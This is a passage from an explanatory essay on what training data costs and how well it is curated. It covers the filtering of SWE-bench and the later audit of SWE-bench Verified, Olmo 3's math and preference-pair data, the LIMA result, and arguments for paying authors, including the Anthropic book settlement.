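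Software is the main exception, because programmers routinely save old versions of their code, describe faults in writing and create automatic tests. Even there, few of the records make usable tasks. SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can fix real software faults, started with just over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public projects. It kept the 11,407, about one in eight, that had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem and changed a test. It then dropped about 80% of those because the old software could not be rebuilt or the tests would not run properly, which left 2,294 tasks.

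Many of those tasks were still faulty. OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python programmers to review 1,699 of them. The programmers flagged more than two-thirds for removal because the description left out something essential, the tests were unfair or there was another serious problem. OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. A later audit checked only the tasks that looked suspicious and found that about a sixth of the 500 were broken too, so at most about 417 were sound.

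Neither OpenAI nor Hall gives the cost of the review. If each task took one programmer an hour, at the $120 rate for software engineers, the review would have cost about $204,000, or about $400 for each task in the final set. More careful reviewing would have cost more and might still have missed some faults. A reviewer can easily miss a test that rejects a correct solution, because noticing the fault requires thinking of a solution that the test's author didn't.

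The review was still worth doing, since it cut the share of tasks with known problems from more than two-thirds to about a sixth. But the problems that remained weaken the idea that human curation would have given pretraining clean text. The reviewers were specialists checking fewer than two thousand items, and they had a working program to test each one against. A person skimming web pages would have much less evidence to judge by.

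Mistakes of this kind can do more harm in training than in a test like SWE-bench. A model sees a false web page alongside other pages on the same subject, but it may attempt one training task many times, and a faulty grader gives it the wrong reward each time. Public tasks also leak into pretraining text. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark was no longer useful, partly because models had already seen some of the problems in training.

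Hall's argument is weaker for mathematics, where many public problems come with an answer that software can check. *Olmo 3* describes how its developers turned existing collections into 13,300 training problems, mostly automatically. They grouped similar problems and kept one from each group, then dropped those the model already solved in all eight attempts. Training on the remaining problems clearly improved a base model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the developers assigned rewards at random instead, scores on their tests didn't improve, so the gain evidently depended on correct grading.

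In other fields, companies have started to build the missing practice environments. Foody reports that Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises ready-made programming and office tasks, some with graders hidden from the agent. Selling the same tasks to several developers spreads the cost of making them, but it doesn't create a public supply like Common Crawl. The lack of one concerns Hall because his organisation, Open Athena, works on open models.

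### How far a thousand good examples go

Expert work is expensive, and the best-known case that a developer needs very little of it is LIMA, a model that Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained in 2023. They further trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 requests with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

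People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of other systems, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In experiments with a smaller model, training on answers filtered for quality gave better results than training on unfiltered ones, but adding more answers from the same source made no difference. Zhou's team concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

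This was good evidence that a few carefully prepared examples can turn a base model into a decent chatbot. But the test covered only single answers to ordinary requests, and the paper reports that LIMA was less robust than commercial systems. The result doesn't show whether 1,000 examples can teach a model to repair software over many steps or solve competition mathematics.

Later work found uses for much more data. The Olmo 3 developers trained models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until there were 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME had not levelled off at that point, so the best amount of data depends on the skill. These results don't directly contradict LIMA's, because pairs teach a model something different from LIMA's written answers.

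The developers of Olmo 3 made its pairs without having people write or rank the answers. For some pairs, they treated a large model's answer as the better one and a smaller model's as the worse one. For others, a language model judged the answers. Using both kinds raised the average score of an early version with 7 billion parameters from 51.9 to 60.4. LIMA's finding that post-training can work with very little human writing has therefore held up better than the idea that it needs very little data.

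### Paying the authors of existing text

Developers pay a lawyer hundreds of dollars to write a page for post-training, but usually pay nothing for a similar page that another lawyer once put on a website. Kandpal and Raffel argue that the second lawyer should be paid too, partly because models can compete with the people whose work they learned from. The usual objection is that this is impractical, because a developer would have to find billions of authors, most of whose pages would be worth a tiny amount each.

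Kandpal and Raffel accept that this is hard. HTML has a standard way to name a page's author, but few sites use it, and developers need more than a name to send someone money. Asking for consent first would also be a big change, because robots.txt only lets site owners opt out. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore even that file.

Developers can avoid part of the dispute by using text whose owners already allow reuse, although an open licence doesn't pay those owners. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This shows that a useful model can be trained on such text, but not whether there is enough of it to supply the tens of trillions of tokens that developers now use.

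Books are easier to pay for because they have known owners. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, 20 times the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel's minimum-wage method gives for a 70,000-word novel. For a book of that length, $3,000 is about $32,000 per million tokens, roughly a fifth of the cost of having a lawyer write new text. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V4's pretraining text would cost about $1 trillion.

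Anthropic paid that price to settle claims over how it had obtained the books, so the settlement does not establish a price for training on them. In June 2025 the judge in the case had ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, which other courts need not follow, a developer could buy one copy of each novel, scan it and train on it, and the author would earn the royalty on a single sale.
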